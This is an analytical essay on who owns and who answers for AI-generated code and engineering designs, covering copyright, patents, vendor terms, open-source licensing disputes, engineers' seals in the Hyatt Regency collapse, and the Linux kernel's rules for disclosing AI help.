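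Trade secret law is a partial substitute, since it can protect valuable code that a firm takes reasonable steps to keep secret, whoever or whatever wrote it. This gives firms a reason to keep AI-generated code closed, which makes outsiders less likely to find faults. The Therac-25's manufacturer kept its software closed when hospitals asked to see it.

The human-author rule also applies to engineering drawings. Even when a person makes the drawing, copyright generally prevents others from copying it but not from building the machine it shows. American copyright law also protects building designs, though the Copyright Office's regulations exclude bridges and walkways. Patents therefore matter more for many engineering designs.

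### The British rule on computer-generated works

British law can give copyright to a work that has no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work counts as its author. The London law firm RPC, in *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, takes this to be usually the person who enters the prompts. If so, the pump manufacturer would hold the British copyright in the smoothing routine for 50 years.

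That result isn't certain. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court held that the person who devised a video game, not its player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. A model developer could try a similar argument, although vendors usually give up any such claim in their terms. British courts also expect an original work to be its author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to apply when there is no author.

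The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, may lead to the rule's repeal. According to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*, ministers found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection, and propose to remove it unless evidence of its value appears. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) notes that ministers have put off the decision while they monitor the rule. The lack of evidence may not mean much, because copyright in Britain needs no registration, and a firm can rely on section 9(3) for years without creating any public record unless a dispute reaches court.

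### Inventorship of AI-assisted designs

A patent protects how an invention works, so a precise technical instruction can count for more than it does in copyright. Suppose an engineer at the manufacturer uses a generative design program to create a lighter bracket for the pump and chooses one with an unusual internal lattice from the program's 200 candidate shapes. Under American law, only a person can be an inventor, and inventorship depends on conception, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

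In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told its examiners to assess each person's contribution to an AI-assisted invention with a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. One factor in the test is whether the person contributed significantly to the conception. The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach and applied the same standard to every invention, with or without AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Patent and Trademark Office released Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, the joint-inventor test is now used only to compare one person's contribution with another's. An AI system is legally a tool, so an engineer who works alone with one has no joint inventor.

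But she must still have conceived the invention. If she had the idea for the lattice and used the program to work out its dimensions, she clearly did. If she only stated the loads and recognised a good result, a challenger could argue that she had a goal, not an invention. Dinsmore's *Revised Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (Implements Executive Order 14179)* notes that the USPTO presumes the people named on an application are the real inventors, so the office is unlikely to raise this objection itself.

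Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, argue that the new guidance changes the emphasis but not the law, since both versions rest on the same court decisions. If they are right, the manufacturer may find the patent easier to get than to defend. If it sued a competitor, the competitor could demand the design program's records and use them to argue that no person had conceived the bracket.

### Copyright registration as origin disclosure

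The U.S. Copyright Office asks applicants whether they used AI, but the USPTO doesn't routinely do so. Copyright registration is optional, though the owner of an American work normally needs it before suing for infringement. The Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to describe what people contributed and exclude any AI-generated content that is "more than de minimis" (more than trivial). It sets no percentage or number of lines for that threshold. Applicants must not list an AI tool or its vendor as an author merely because they used the tool.

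The declaration can be very short. In a training session recorded in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Works with AI Transcript*, staff told applicants that a simple statement would suffice. The pump manufacturer could claim its program and exclude "alarm smoothing routine generated by artificial intelligence". The register would then show that AI had written that part, but not how the manufacturer had tested it.

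An applicant who doesn't disclose AI-generated material risks losing the benefits of copyright registration. The Copyright Office can cancel a registration if essential information is missing. In an infringement case, a court can disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known. The Copyright Act also allows a fine of up to $2,500 for a knowingly false statement about an important fact.

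These penalties don't always apply. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a registration can survive an honest mistake about the law as well as about the facts. And if people wrote most of the pump's program, the Office would probably have registered it anyway, with the AI routine excluded. The manufacturer could then argue that failing to disclose the routine had made no difference.

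Some applicants do comply. The Office had registered hundreds of works with AI-generated material by January 2025. Schliep (2026), in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*, put the figure above 6,000 in April 2026, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Copyright Office Has Registered 7,000+ AI-Element Claims* reports more than 7,000 by 12 May. The Office receives about half a million applications a year, or roughly 1.6 million from when the guidance was published to 12 May, so about 0.4% led to such a registration.

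That percentage seems low given how many people use AI, but nobody knows how many of the other applications should have mentioned it, so the compliance rate is unknown. The Office has little means of finding out, because for a computer program it usually receives only the first and last 25 pages of source code and relies on applicants to describe the rest truthfully. Applicants also have a strong reason to declare as little as possible, because they give up their claim to whatever they declare.

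### What the vendors promise

Vendors' contracts divide these risks between the vendor and the customer. The table summarises the business terms of three large services in 2025. Vendors revise these terms often, so the version a firm agreed to may differ. An infringement indemnity is the vendor's promise to defend the customer, and to pay, if someone else claims that the output copies their work.

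| Service | Title to output | Quality of output | Infringement indemnity | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub claims no ownership | Customer is responsible for the suggestions it uses | Yes, if the customer blocks suggestions that match public code | Code that differs from the suggestion |
| OpenAI | OpenAI transfers any rights it has | No warranty | Yes | Output that the customer changed or combined with other products; ignored filters |
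| Anthropic | Anthropic transfers any rights it has | No warranty | Yes, for paid use | Claims that arise from the customer's changes or combinations; patents |

A vendor that transfers "any rights it has" may be transferring nothing. The clause still stops the vendor from claiming the code later, but it doesn't stop another customer from receiving and using similar code. The indemnities come mainly with business plans, so an engineer who uses a personal subscription at work may leave her employer without one.

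An engineer who rewrites the agent's code strengthens her employer's claim to copyright but may weaken its indemnity, because the indemnities have exceptions for changed output. Anthropic's exception applies only to claims that arise from the change itself, so its indemnity should still cover copied code that she left alone. OpenAI's exception is broader, and because nearly all useful code is used alongside other code, a court might have to decide how much protection is left.

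None of these indemnities covers the late alarm, because it is a malfunction, not an infringement. OpenAI and Anthropic also generally limit their liability to about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the manufacturer spent $50,000 a year on the agent and owed the patient $1 million, it could recover at most $50,000, and only if it could show that the vendor had broken the contract. Software firms have long owned their code while disclaiming liability for it, but here the manufacturer is responsible for the routine and may own no rights in it.

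A consultant can get into similar trouble through a contract. Suppose she promises to transfer the copyright in a control program to her client and then has an AI agent write most of it. She must answer for the program if it fails, and even if it works, the client may complain that she sold a copyright that doesn't exist. She can avoid that complaint by telling the client about the AI before they sign and promising only the rights she has.

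### Open-source licences

Open-source licences depend on copyright, because people need a licence only to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must offer it, with its source code, on the same terms, a condition known as copyleft. If an AI agent writes a new part of a GPL program and nobody holds copyright in that part, a company could probably copy that part into a closed-source product without following the licence.

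The company would first have to identify those parts. Commit trailers that name an agent could help it find them, so a project that discloses AI use carefully may make its own licence easier to avoid. The parts that people wrote would remain protected, as would their creative arrangement of the whole.

Generated code can also contain someone else's protected code. In a suit filed in 2022, programmers accused GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI of letting Copilot reproduce open-source code without the authors' names or licence terms. Their complaint included examples of nearly word-for-word reproduction. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits removing or altering such information. The appeals court rejected this claim on 16 September 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, in a decision written by Judge Eric Miller. The court held that Copilot creates a new work that never contained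 the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy.

The court didn't decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, or whether a customer who publishes it does. It also declined to consider a separate theory about the code that went into the models, because the programmers had forfeited it, and two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal. Ignorance is no defence to infringement in American law, so the pump manufacturer could be liable for a copied GPL routine even if nobody there recognised it. A court could award damages or stop sales of the pump's software, though the GPL doesn't automatically force a firm to publish its own code.

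In March 2026, a dispute broke out over chardet, a program that detects which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the Lesser GPL (LGPL), a milder copyleft licence. Chardet was a port of Mozilla's software (Meeker, *The Chardet Controversy*). Dan Blanchard, who had handled every release since 2012, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite it and issued version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which allows use in closed products. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

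Pilgrim said Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because he knew the old code well and adding a "fancy code generator" gave him no new rights. Programmers who want to copy what a program does without infringing often use a "clean room", in which the people who write the new version never see the old one. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to produce independent code. He had started with an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and a comparison tool found almost no similarity between the versions. But the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Claude had accessed the old source at one point, and Claude's training data almost certainly included chardet too.

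Low similarity doesn't prove that the new version is independent. Corbet points out that a translation into another programming language would also look very different, and most people would still call it derived. A better test is whether any protected expression survived. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, who saw no basis for requiring that licence because nobody had identified any protected expression carried over into the new version. On that evidence Blanchard has the stronger case, though no court has tested it.

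Blanchard said that he designed, reviewed and revised every part of chardet 7.0.0 but didn't write the code by hand. If the Copyright Office's approach is right, much of that version may have no copyright, and the MIT licence's one real condition, that copies must include its notice, may be unenforceable for those parts. To show that the work was independent, Blanchard published the plans he used with Claude. Someone who wanted to ignore his licence could use the same plans to argue that Claude, not Blanchard, wrote the code.

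## The engineer's seal and work the engineer did not draw

Licensed engineers routinely seal drawings that assistants, technicians or other firms prepared. The seal means that the engineer directed the work and takes responsibility for it, whereas a copyright claim depends on who created the work. Licensing boards and courts have spent decades deciding how closely the engineer must have been involved, so they already had rules to apply when AI systems began to produce drawings.

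### Responsible charge

In the United States, state boards license engineers and require education, experience and exams. A board can suspend or revoke a licence, or limit the kinds of work an engineer may take on. Many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so the infusion pump would probably reach hospitals without an engineer's seal. The structural drawings for a hotel need a seal, and the engineer who seals them is the building's engineer of record.

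Engineers may seal only work over which they had responsible charge, meaning direct control and supervision. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) quotes the state's detailed rule on this. The engineer must have the authority to "change, reject or approve" the work, while it is in progress and once it is finished. The engineer must also know the project's needs and limits and be able to answer questions about the decisions. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a training presentation from the same board, adds that engineers must keep their calculations and other records, and that they bear the burden of proving responsible charge.

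The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a similar definition. Its *Responsible Charge* describes an engineer who is "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Someone who only reviews documents after others have prepared them doesn't qualify. Read strictly, this rules out an obvious way of using AI, which is to request a drawing and check it once it is finished. NSPE's definition is not law, but North Carolina's rule also covers work in progress.

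Missouri's courts were more lenient in a case where another licensed professional had drawn the plans. In *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008), an architect refused to seal the revised plans for a warehouse until the builder paid him another $17,000. The builder hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, instead. Bird did the structural and storm water calculations, revised the roof, moved a doorway and sealed every page. The licensing board suspended Bird for three years because he had not supervised the architect. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the law on seals "only allocates personal responsibility" and doesn't require everything under a seal to be the engineer's original work.

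The court read the requirement of personal supervision as applying to work by people without a licence, such as draftsmen. An AI system has no licence either, so on this reasoning an engineer would have to supervise its work as closely as a draftsman's. The current statute, section 327.411 of the Missouri Revised Statutes (2026), is stricter. It requires engineers to prepare or personally supervise everything they seal, and makes them responsible for the contents even if another licensed professional drafted them.

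### How one rod became two

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell onto a crowded dance in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200. The hotel had been open for about a year. The fourth-floor walkway had hung directly above the second-floor one.

In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through hollow beams under the fourth-floor walkway to the beams under the second-floor walkway. Nuts on the rods, beneath the beams, held up each walkway. The steel fabricator, Havens, wanted to avoid cutting a screw thread along so much of each rod, so it replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the upper walkway and one from the upper walkway to the lower one.

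Two people hanging from a rope can illustrate the change. If both hold the rope, each person's grip supports one body. If the lower person lets go and holds the upper person's ankles, the rope carries the same total weight, but the upper person's grip must support two bodies. At the Hyatt, the grip was the connection between the upper beam and its rod. Texas A&M University's *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* gives the federal investigators' figures, and the rest of this table follows from them. A kip is 1,000 pounds of force.

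| Each fourth-floor connection | One long rod | Two short rods |
|---|---|---|
| Load it was meant to carry | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
| Strength the building code required (1.67 times the load) | 33.9 kips | 68.0 kips |
| Approximate strength, from tests | 20.5 kips | 20.5 kips |
| Actual strength as a share of the requirement | 60% | 30% |

The original design already violated the building code, but it could just about have held its intended load. The version Havens built could hold only half that load.

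### Who approved the change

Jack Gillum was the engineer of record, and Daniel Duncan ran the project for him day to day. According to Hoke, the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), Gillum was responsible for about ten such engineers, each with six or seven projects. Gillum therefore had some 60 or 70 projects under him, and he said he could not personally oversee every part of each design.

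Havens testified that it had telephoned Gillum's firm to get approval for the two-rod version. The firm denied at the disciplinary hearings that it received the call. In Hoke's account, Duncan approved the change by telephone, expecting a written request that never came. Havens then had a sudden increase in work and passed its shop drawings, which a fabricator uses to make the parts, to an outside detailer. The detailer thought an engineer had already designed the connection, so he did no calculations for it.

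The 42 shop drawings reached Gillum's firm on 16 February 1979 with a request for quick approval. A technician reviewed them but did no calculations for the connections either. Duncan spot-checked parts of the set. The firm returned the drawings ten days later with Gillum's seal on them. According to Texas A&M University's chronology, Duncan received his own state licence the following day.

In *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, Rechtien (2014), an engineer and lawyer, traces the confusion to the original drawings. Duncan said he had meant the fabricator, Havens, to design the connections, but his drawings didn't give the loads Havens would have needed. Havens therefore took the sketch for a finished design, and each side thought the other had done the calculation.

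Gillum's firm had another chance to find the mistake that October, when part of the lobby's roof collapsed during construction. The firm promised to check every steel connection in the structure, not just those in the roof, and later assured the owner that the whole lobby was safe. The owner also made a poor decision. The firm had asked three times for a representative on site during construction, but the owner declined because of the cost.

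### What the seal meant in court

Missouri's licensing board brought charges in 1984. Gillum, Duncan and the firm lost their right to practise engineering in the state, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988). The court held that by sealing the plans, Gillum became responsible for "the entire engineering project and all documents connected therewith", including the connections, "whether he in fact designs them himself or not".

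Gillum argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but the court held that custom could not override the licensing statute. It also held that the care an engineer owes is "directly proportional to the potential for harm", so an oversight that might be excusable in a handrail could be gross negligence in a walkway over a crowd. The firm had not followed its own rules requiring a detailed check of special connections, which the court treated as further evidence against the firm. Gillum's refusal to accept responsibility itself counted as unprofessional conduct.

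ASCE was more lenient with Gillum than the court was. Its conduct committee wanted to expel him, but its board of directors found him "vicariously responsible" and not guilty of gross negligence, and suspended him for three years. ASCE and the court agreed that the seal made him answerable for the connection, but disagreed about how much he was personally to blame. The court has the better argument, because Gillum could have made sure that somebody checked a connection on which so many lives depended, even if he couldn't do it himself.

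*Duncan* has limits as a precedent. It was a disciplinary case, so the board didn't have to prove that each failing had caused the collapse, and the court didn't decide who owed the victims money. According to *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*, a legal reference text, people suing engineers in Missouri often cite *Duncan* to argue that a seal alone creates a duty to pay damages.

ASCE later adopted a report giving structural engineers full responsibility for their design projects. But Circo (2005), in *When Specialty Designs Cause Building Disasters*, finds that the primary legacy of the collapse was construction contracts that shield a project's engineers from other firms' design errors. Circo had hoped for stricter legal control of how engineers share design work. His statement that the fabricator designed the fatal connections is too simple, since it seems nobody really designed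 them. But his point about contracts explains how both changes could happen at once, because a contract can settle which firm pays for a mistake while the licensing board can still discipline the engineer who sealed the design.

### An ethics case about AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes nonbinding opinions on hypothetical cases to guide engineers. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (case 24-2) concerns an environmental engineer called Engineer A. A client wanted a report on a contaminant in a site's groundwater and plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident in writing, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI for both the report and the plans and didn't tell the client.

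For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information into an AI program and refined the prompt a few times. The engineer then checked key facts against journal articles, searched online for copied phrases and changed some of the wording. The client said the report read as if two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied. For the plans, Engineer A used an unfamiliar drafting tool that was new to the market, and reviewed the result only cursorily. The client found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

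The Board reached three conclusions:

1. The use of AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and checked the text thoroughly, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations.
2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. Engineer A acted unethically by sealing them without having maintained responsible charge.
3. Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

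The first two conclusions are hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition of responsible charge. The Board quoted that definition when it criticised the plans, but an AI had also drafted the report before Engineer A reviewed it. Engineer A had observed the site for over a year and could probably judge every statement in the report. In practice, the Board seems to have cared more about the engineer's knowledge and the depth of the review than about who produced the first draft.

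The third conclusion conflicts with the Board's own discussion, where the Board wrote that AI had "fundamentally shaped the report and design documents, warranting disclosure" under a section of NSPE's code that requires engineers to give credit where it is due. In the conclusion, the Board instead compares AI with other design software and finds no obligation to disclose it. The section on credit is mandatory, so it is hard to read the discussion as describing good practice and the conclusion as setting the minimum. Credit is also an odd basis for disclosure, because an AI system has no reputation to protect. A better reason to disclose AI use is that the client needs to decide how closely to check the work.

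The rule on confidentiality also partly undoes the third conclusion, because an engineer who asks permission to upload a client's data to an AI service will normally have to explain why, which tells the client about the AI. The Board described the software as "open-sourced" and treated the upload as if it had made the data public. Uploading data to some online services does make it public, but an engineer can run open-source software on a private computer without sending the data anywhere. Under case 24-2, that engineer could still use AI without telling the client.

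### What professional bodies now ask for

American licensing boards have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors saw no need for a new rule. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool. Engineers must review its output, protect clients' data and stay within their own field of competence.

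North Carolina's guidelines, approved in July 2025, go further. Engineers must be able to reproduce the AI's output without using AI, and must keep records of the program's inputs and outputs. The first requirement could be very demanding, because if a generative design program tests 200 shapes for a bracket, no engineer could repeat the search by hand. A sensible reading is that the engineer must be able to show independently, using ordinary calculations or conventional software, that the chosen bracket is strong enough.

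In 2025, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards, adopted a position statement that calls for independent checks of AI output and clear documentation of methods, data and assumptions. It also encourages boards to write their own rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to engineers in January in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but pointed out that Idaho had not made it law. Neither NCEES nor the boards in Texas and North Carolina tell engineers to inform clients about AI.

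In July 2024, ASCE adopted the position that AI cannot replace the judgement of a licensed engineer (ASCE, 2024). Florida's licensing board, FBPE, asked in a newsletter whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something that an algorithm produced. It answered that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work. That answer establishes who is responsible for the work, but not whether the engineer's review will find the mistakes.

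PEGNL, the regulator for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, has taken a different position on disclosure. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires engineers and geoscientists to disclose AI use to clients, regulators or other affected parties when it "materially influences a deliverable". They must also tell clients when AI affects a project's results, timing or cost, and keep records of the tool, its version, what it did and how they checked it. Engineers cannot blame software in a disciplinary hearing, and failure to follow the guideline can itself lead to discipline.

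Under PEGNL's guideline, Engineer A would have had to tell the client about both the report and the plans. But PEGNL doesn't define "materially", and another passage requires *all* reports that involved AI to reference the tools. Since PEGNL's definition of AI includes predictive analytics, that passage could cover software that engineers have used for years. If every report carries such a note, clients may stop reading the notes.

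Surveyors also have an international standard. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, a professional body based in Britain, set its standard to apply to all members from 9 March 2026, according to Sensors and Systems' *RICS releases first global standard for responsible use of AI in surveying* (2025).

In *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023), NSPE also proposed holding people who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety to the standards of engineering licensure. Its position now includes people who deploy such systems. If states adopted this, a tool vendor might need a licensed engineer to take responsibility for a structural design program. The developer of a general-purpose model could argue that its model has no *direct* impact on safety until an engineer relies on the output.

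Boards have limited means of enforcing any of this. By Evans's figures, North Carolina's board had more than 41,000 licensees and 164 cases in its 2025 financial year, and the board started only 12% of them. Most came from the public and from other engineers and surveyors. A board is therefore unlikely to learn about careless use of AI until someone notices a fault. Evans also reports that fraudulent use of seals has increased across the country, often by freelancers who attach a real engineer's licence number to their own work, and says that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents. He asks whether engineers will eventually have to use only authenticated electronic seals. Such seals would help a client confirm who had sealed a drawing, but not whether the engineer had checked it.

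### Clients and insurers

Clients can require disclosure even when a licensing board doesn't. In the ACEC Research Institute's interviews, most public infrastructure owners showed little interest in whether engineers used AI. "I don't really care whether you use AI," one said, adding that what counted was the right answer. But a couple of participants had noticed owners adding AI clauses to contracts, covering permitted uses, confidentiality, disclosure, prior approval and limits on sensitive projects. The Institute chose its participants for their range of experience, so the interviews can't show how common such clauses are.

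The insurance and legal specialists in the study said that liability comes from a failure to take reasonable care, whether or not the engineer used AI. The Institute advises firms to review their insurance as they use more AI, but doesn't list any conditions that insurers impose. The study's participants generally wanted engineers to record their judgements, such as which assumptions they had accepted or rejected, rather than every exchange with an AI. North Carolina's guidelines call for far more, including comprehensive records of all data inputs. An engineer there would be unwise to record only judgements, because the board expects engineers to prove responsible charge from their records.

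AI can also make it easier for others to challenge a design. EPIC Insurance Brokers & Consultants (2025) described a contractor who ran a designer's plans through an AI program and within an hour sent back 30 change order requests, which typically ask for changes to the work or the price. This is one broker's anecdote and doesn't establish how many of the requests were justified, but it suggests that clients and contractors may soon check drawings with AI whether or not the designer discloses anything.

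### Software, junior engineer or fabricator

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what AI resembles. Three comparisons are common or useful, and each implies different duties:

| AI compared with | What the engineer should do | What the client should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting software | Know the program's limits and check its results | Nothing, unless the contract requires it |
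| A junior engineer | Set the constraints, follow the work and question the reasoning | Usually nothing about who drafted what |
| An outside fabricator | Agree in writing who designs each part, supply the loads and check what comes back | Which parts came from outside and who answers for them |

In case 90-6, NSPE's ethics board decided that engineers could seal documents they had made with computer-aided design (CAD) programs. It already distinguished between programs that merely help with drawing and those that might become a "substitute for judgement". Comparing AI tools to CAD programs works well when the tool draws a connection the engineer has already calculated, but less well when it fills in details the engineer never specified.

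A conventional structural program also gives the same answer for the same input, so engineers can test it on problems with known solutions. A language model may design one connection correctly and make a mistake on the next. PEGNL accepts that engineers often can't fully verify such a model and asks them to review its output more closely instead. Engineers who treat AI as ordinary software may therefore not check its output carefully enough.

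The best guide to checking an AI's work is how an engineer checks a junior engineer's. In case 24-2, the ethics board said that an engineer should give an AI or an intern guidelines and constraints, challenge their recommendations and understand the results. The Missouri court also took the view that unlicensed people need supervision. But an intern can visit the site, remember last year's mistake and refuse to continue, much as Roger Boisjoly tried to stop the Challenger launch. An AI can explain its design, but the explanation may not describe how it arrived at the result.

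Supervision also takes time. Gillum had more projects than he could oversee, and an AI could give one engineer many more drawings to check than ten associates could. Several engineering leaders the ACEC Research Institute interviewed worried that AI may take over the routine calculations by which junior engineers develop judgement. If junior engineers stop doing these calculations, fewer people will later be able to supervise an intern or an AI.

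Treating AI as an outside fabricator helps with a problem that the other two comparisons miss. The Hyatt connection passed between organisations, and each assumed that another had calculated it. Work from an AI can also look finished, so a colleague may assume that the engineer who requested it has done the calculations. A written record of which parts the AI designed and who has checked them would reduce that risk.

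The comparison fails on responsibility because a fabricator, unlike an AI tool, can employ its own licensed engineer, sign a contract and carry insurance. In North Carolina, two engineers can certify parts of the same project if each notes under the seal which subject he or she is responsible for. The Missouri Revised Statutes also allow an engineer to specify which documents a seal covers and disclaim the rest. If an engineer disclaimed a connection designed by AI in this way, no licensed person would be responsible for it, and the AI vendor's terms would probably offer no warranty.

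The safest approach is for the engineer to supervise AI like a junior engineer and record its work like a fabricator's, while keeping responsibility for all of it. Suppose an AI drafting tool, rather than Havens, had replaced each long rod with two short ones to make assembly easier. A note that the tool had changed the connection and that nobody had calculated the new load would have shown Gillum what to check before he used his seal.

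## Sign-off and disclosure rules in software projects

Few programs carry an engineer's seal, but many open-source projects require something a little like one: a "Signed-off-by" line at the end of each commit message, with the contributor's name and email address. By adding this line, contributors vouch for their right to submit the code, not for whether it works.

### What a contributor certifies

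The sign-off line refers to a statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* traces it to litigation in the early 2000s, when a company called SCO Group claimed that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contained its code without permission. The kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, wanted a record of who had submitted each patch and that person's assurance that they had the right to submit it.

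By signing off, a contributor certifies that one of these is true:

1. They created the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence.
2. It is based on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets them submit it with any changes.
3. Another person who certified one of these things gave it to them directly, and they have not changed it.

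Contributors don't have to say which one applies. They also agree that the project may keep a public record of the contribution, including their name, indefinitely. A Linux patch usually has several sign-offs, because each maintainer who passes it on adds another.

The DCO doesn't mention correctness, safety or who pays if the code hurts someone. The Linux Foundation stresses that it is a one-way statement by the contributor, not a contract or a licence. The engineer who had the infusion pump's alarm rewritten could have had the right to submit the new routine and signed it off truthfully, even if the routine delayed the alarm.

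| | Engineer's seal | Signed-off-by under the DCO |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer states | They directed the work and take professional responsibility for it | They have the right to submit the code under the project's licence |
| Who can sign | A licensed engineer | Anyone who contributes |
| Whether it covers safety | Yes | No |
| Who can penalise a bad signature | A licensing board, which can revoke the licence | Mainly the project, which can remove the code and refuse more from that person |

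The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) dates from 2004 and doesn't fit well when an agent wrote the entire patch. Under the first option, contributors certify that they created the patch at least "in part", which someone who only typed an instruction may not honestly be able to say. The second requires some idea of which earlier work the code is based on, which is rarely clear from a model's output, and the third requires another person's certificate. Contributors who edit the agent's code or combine it with their own can probably rely on the first option. But contributors don't have to say which option they are relying on, so a maintainer can't tell whether they considered the question.

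### The Linux kernel's policy

The Linux kernel's leading developers agreed on the outline of an AI policy at their annual Maintainers Summit in December 2025. One of them, Sasha Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, turned the outline into a short document, released with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Levin had promised to write the rules down but not to enforce them.

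The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

That last duty goes well beyond the DCO and brings the sign-off closer to an engineer's seal, but the policy doesn't define "full responsibility" or set a penalty. In practice, contributors have to answer reviewers' questions and fix faults, and those who don't will find it harder to get their next patch accepted. This makes them answerable to the project, but it doesn't by itself make them liable to a patient whose pump runs Linux.

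The policy also introduced a trailer to record the AI's part in the work. Its example, "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", lists the agent, the model and two conventional code-analysis tools. Contributors were to leave out basic tools such as compilers and editors. A contribution "should" include the Assisted-by line, which is a weaker requirement than the rule that an agent "must not" sign off.

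### From a model's name to "LLM"

The trailer drew objections within three months. On 1 July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the agent and model with the plain word "LLM", for large language model. He argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising "while adding little or no useful information". Another developer, Theodore Ts'o, gave the more practical reason that some contributors might be using unreleased models whose names were not yet public (quoted in a reply on the kernel's mailing list, Carvalho Chehab, 2026).

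Jeff Layton, also a kernel developer, wanted to drop the requirement. He pointed out that not everyone followed it and that nobody had made clear why the project was collecting the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the kernel's stable releases, replied that the project should get people to follow it. He explained the purpose as "We want to know if a LLM is being used" and said the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas of the kernel.

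Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, sent Brauner's version to a wider group on 22 July. In *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (Corbet, 2026), he said he was nervous about setting policy without a consensus. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by lines from patches before accepting them, which seemed to undermine the whole policy, and asked whether the change would be enough to end that practice. Removing those lines meant that the kernel's history could lack any record of the AI's involvement even when the contributor had followed the rule.

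The policy uses the plain tag "LLM". Brauner was right that a model's name does little to help someone review a patch. But if one model later turned out to make a particular kind of mistake, maintainers could have used its name to find everything it had helped to write, which they can't do with a tag that only reads "LLM".

Neither version addressed a complaint from David Hildenbrand (2026), another maintainer. He couldn't tell whether contributors had used an LLM if they left out the tag, or how they had used it if they included the tag. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested that contributors list the uses in the tag, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". He had found it easy to teach an agent to add these notes, but he didn't ask Corbet to include them in the July change.

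A disclosure tag can help a reviewer more if it lists everything the AI system produced. If the pump's engineer had written only "[codegen]", the reviewer might have assumed that a person had chosen the tests. The reviewer would know from "[codegen, tests]" that one system had produced both the routine and its tests, and that a flow rate missing from the routine might well be missing from the tests.

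The revised version of *AI Coding Assistants* also contains a procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. The assistant must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write a fix, build it and confirm that it works. It must never send anything itself. If it couldn't reproduce the bug, or couldn't build or test the fix, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers were wasting too much time on unverified reports. A statement that the fix is untested is more useful than the tag because it shows what work remains.

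### The proposal to drop the tag

In October, Levin proposed removing the Assisted-by requirement he had helped introduce. His main evidence, reported in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), was that only about 10% of 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3 had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it on purpose. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported its removal.

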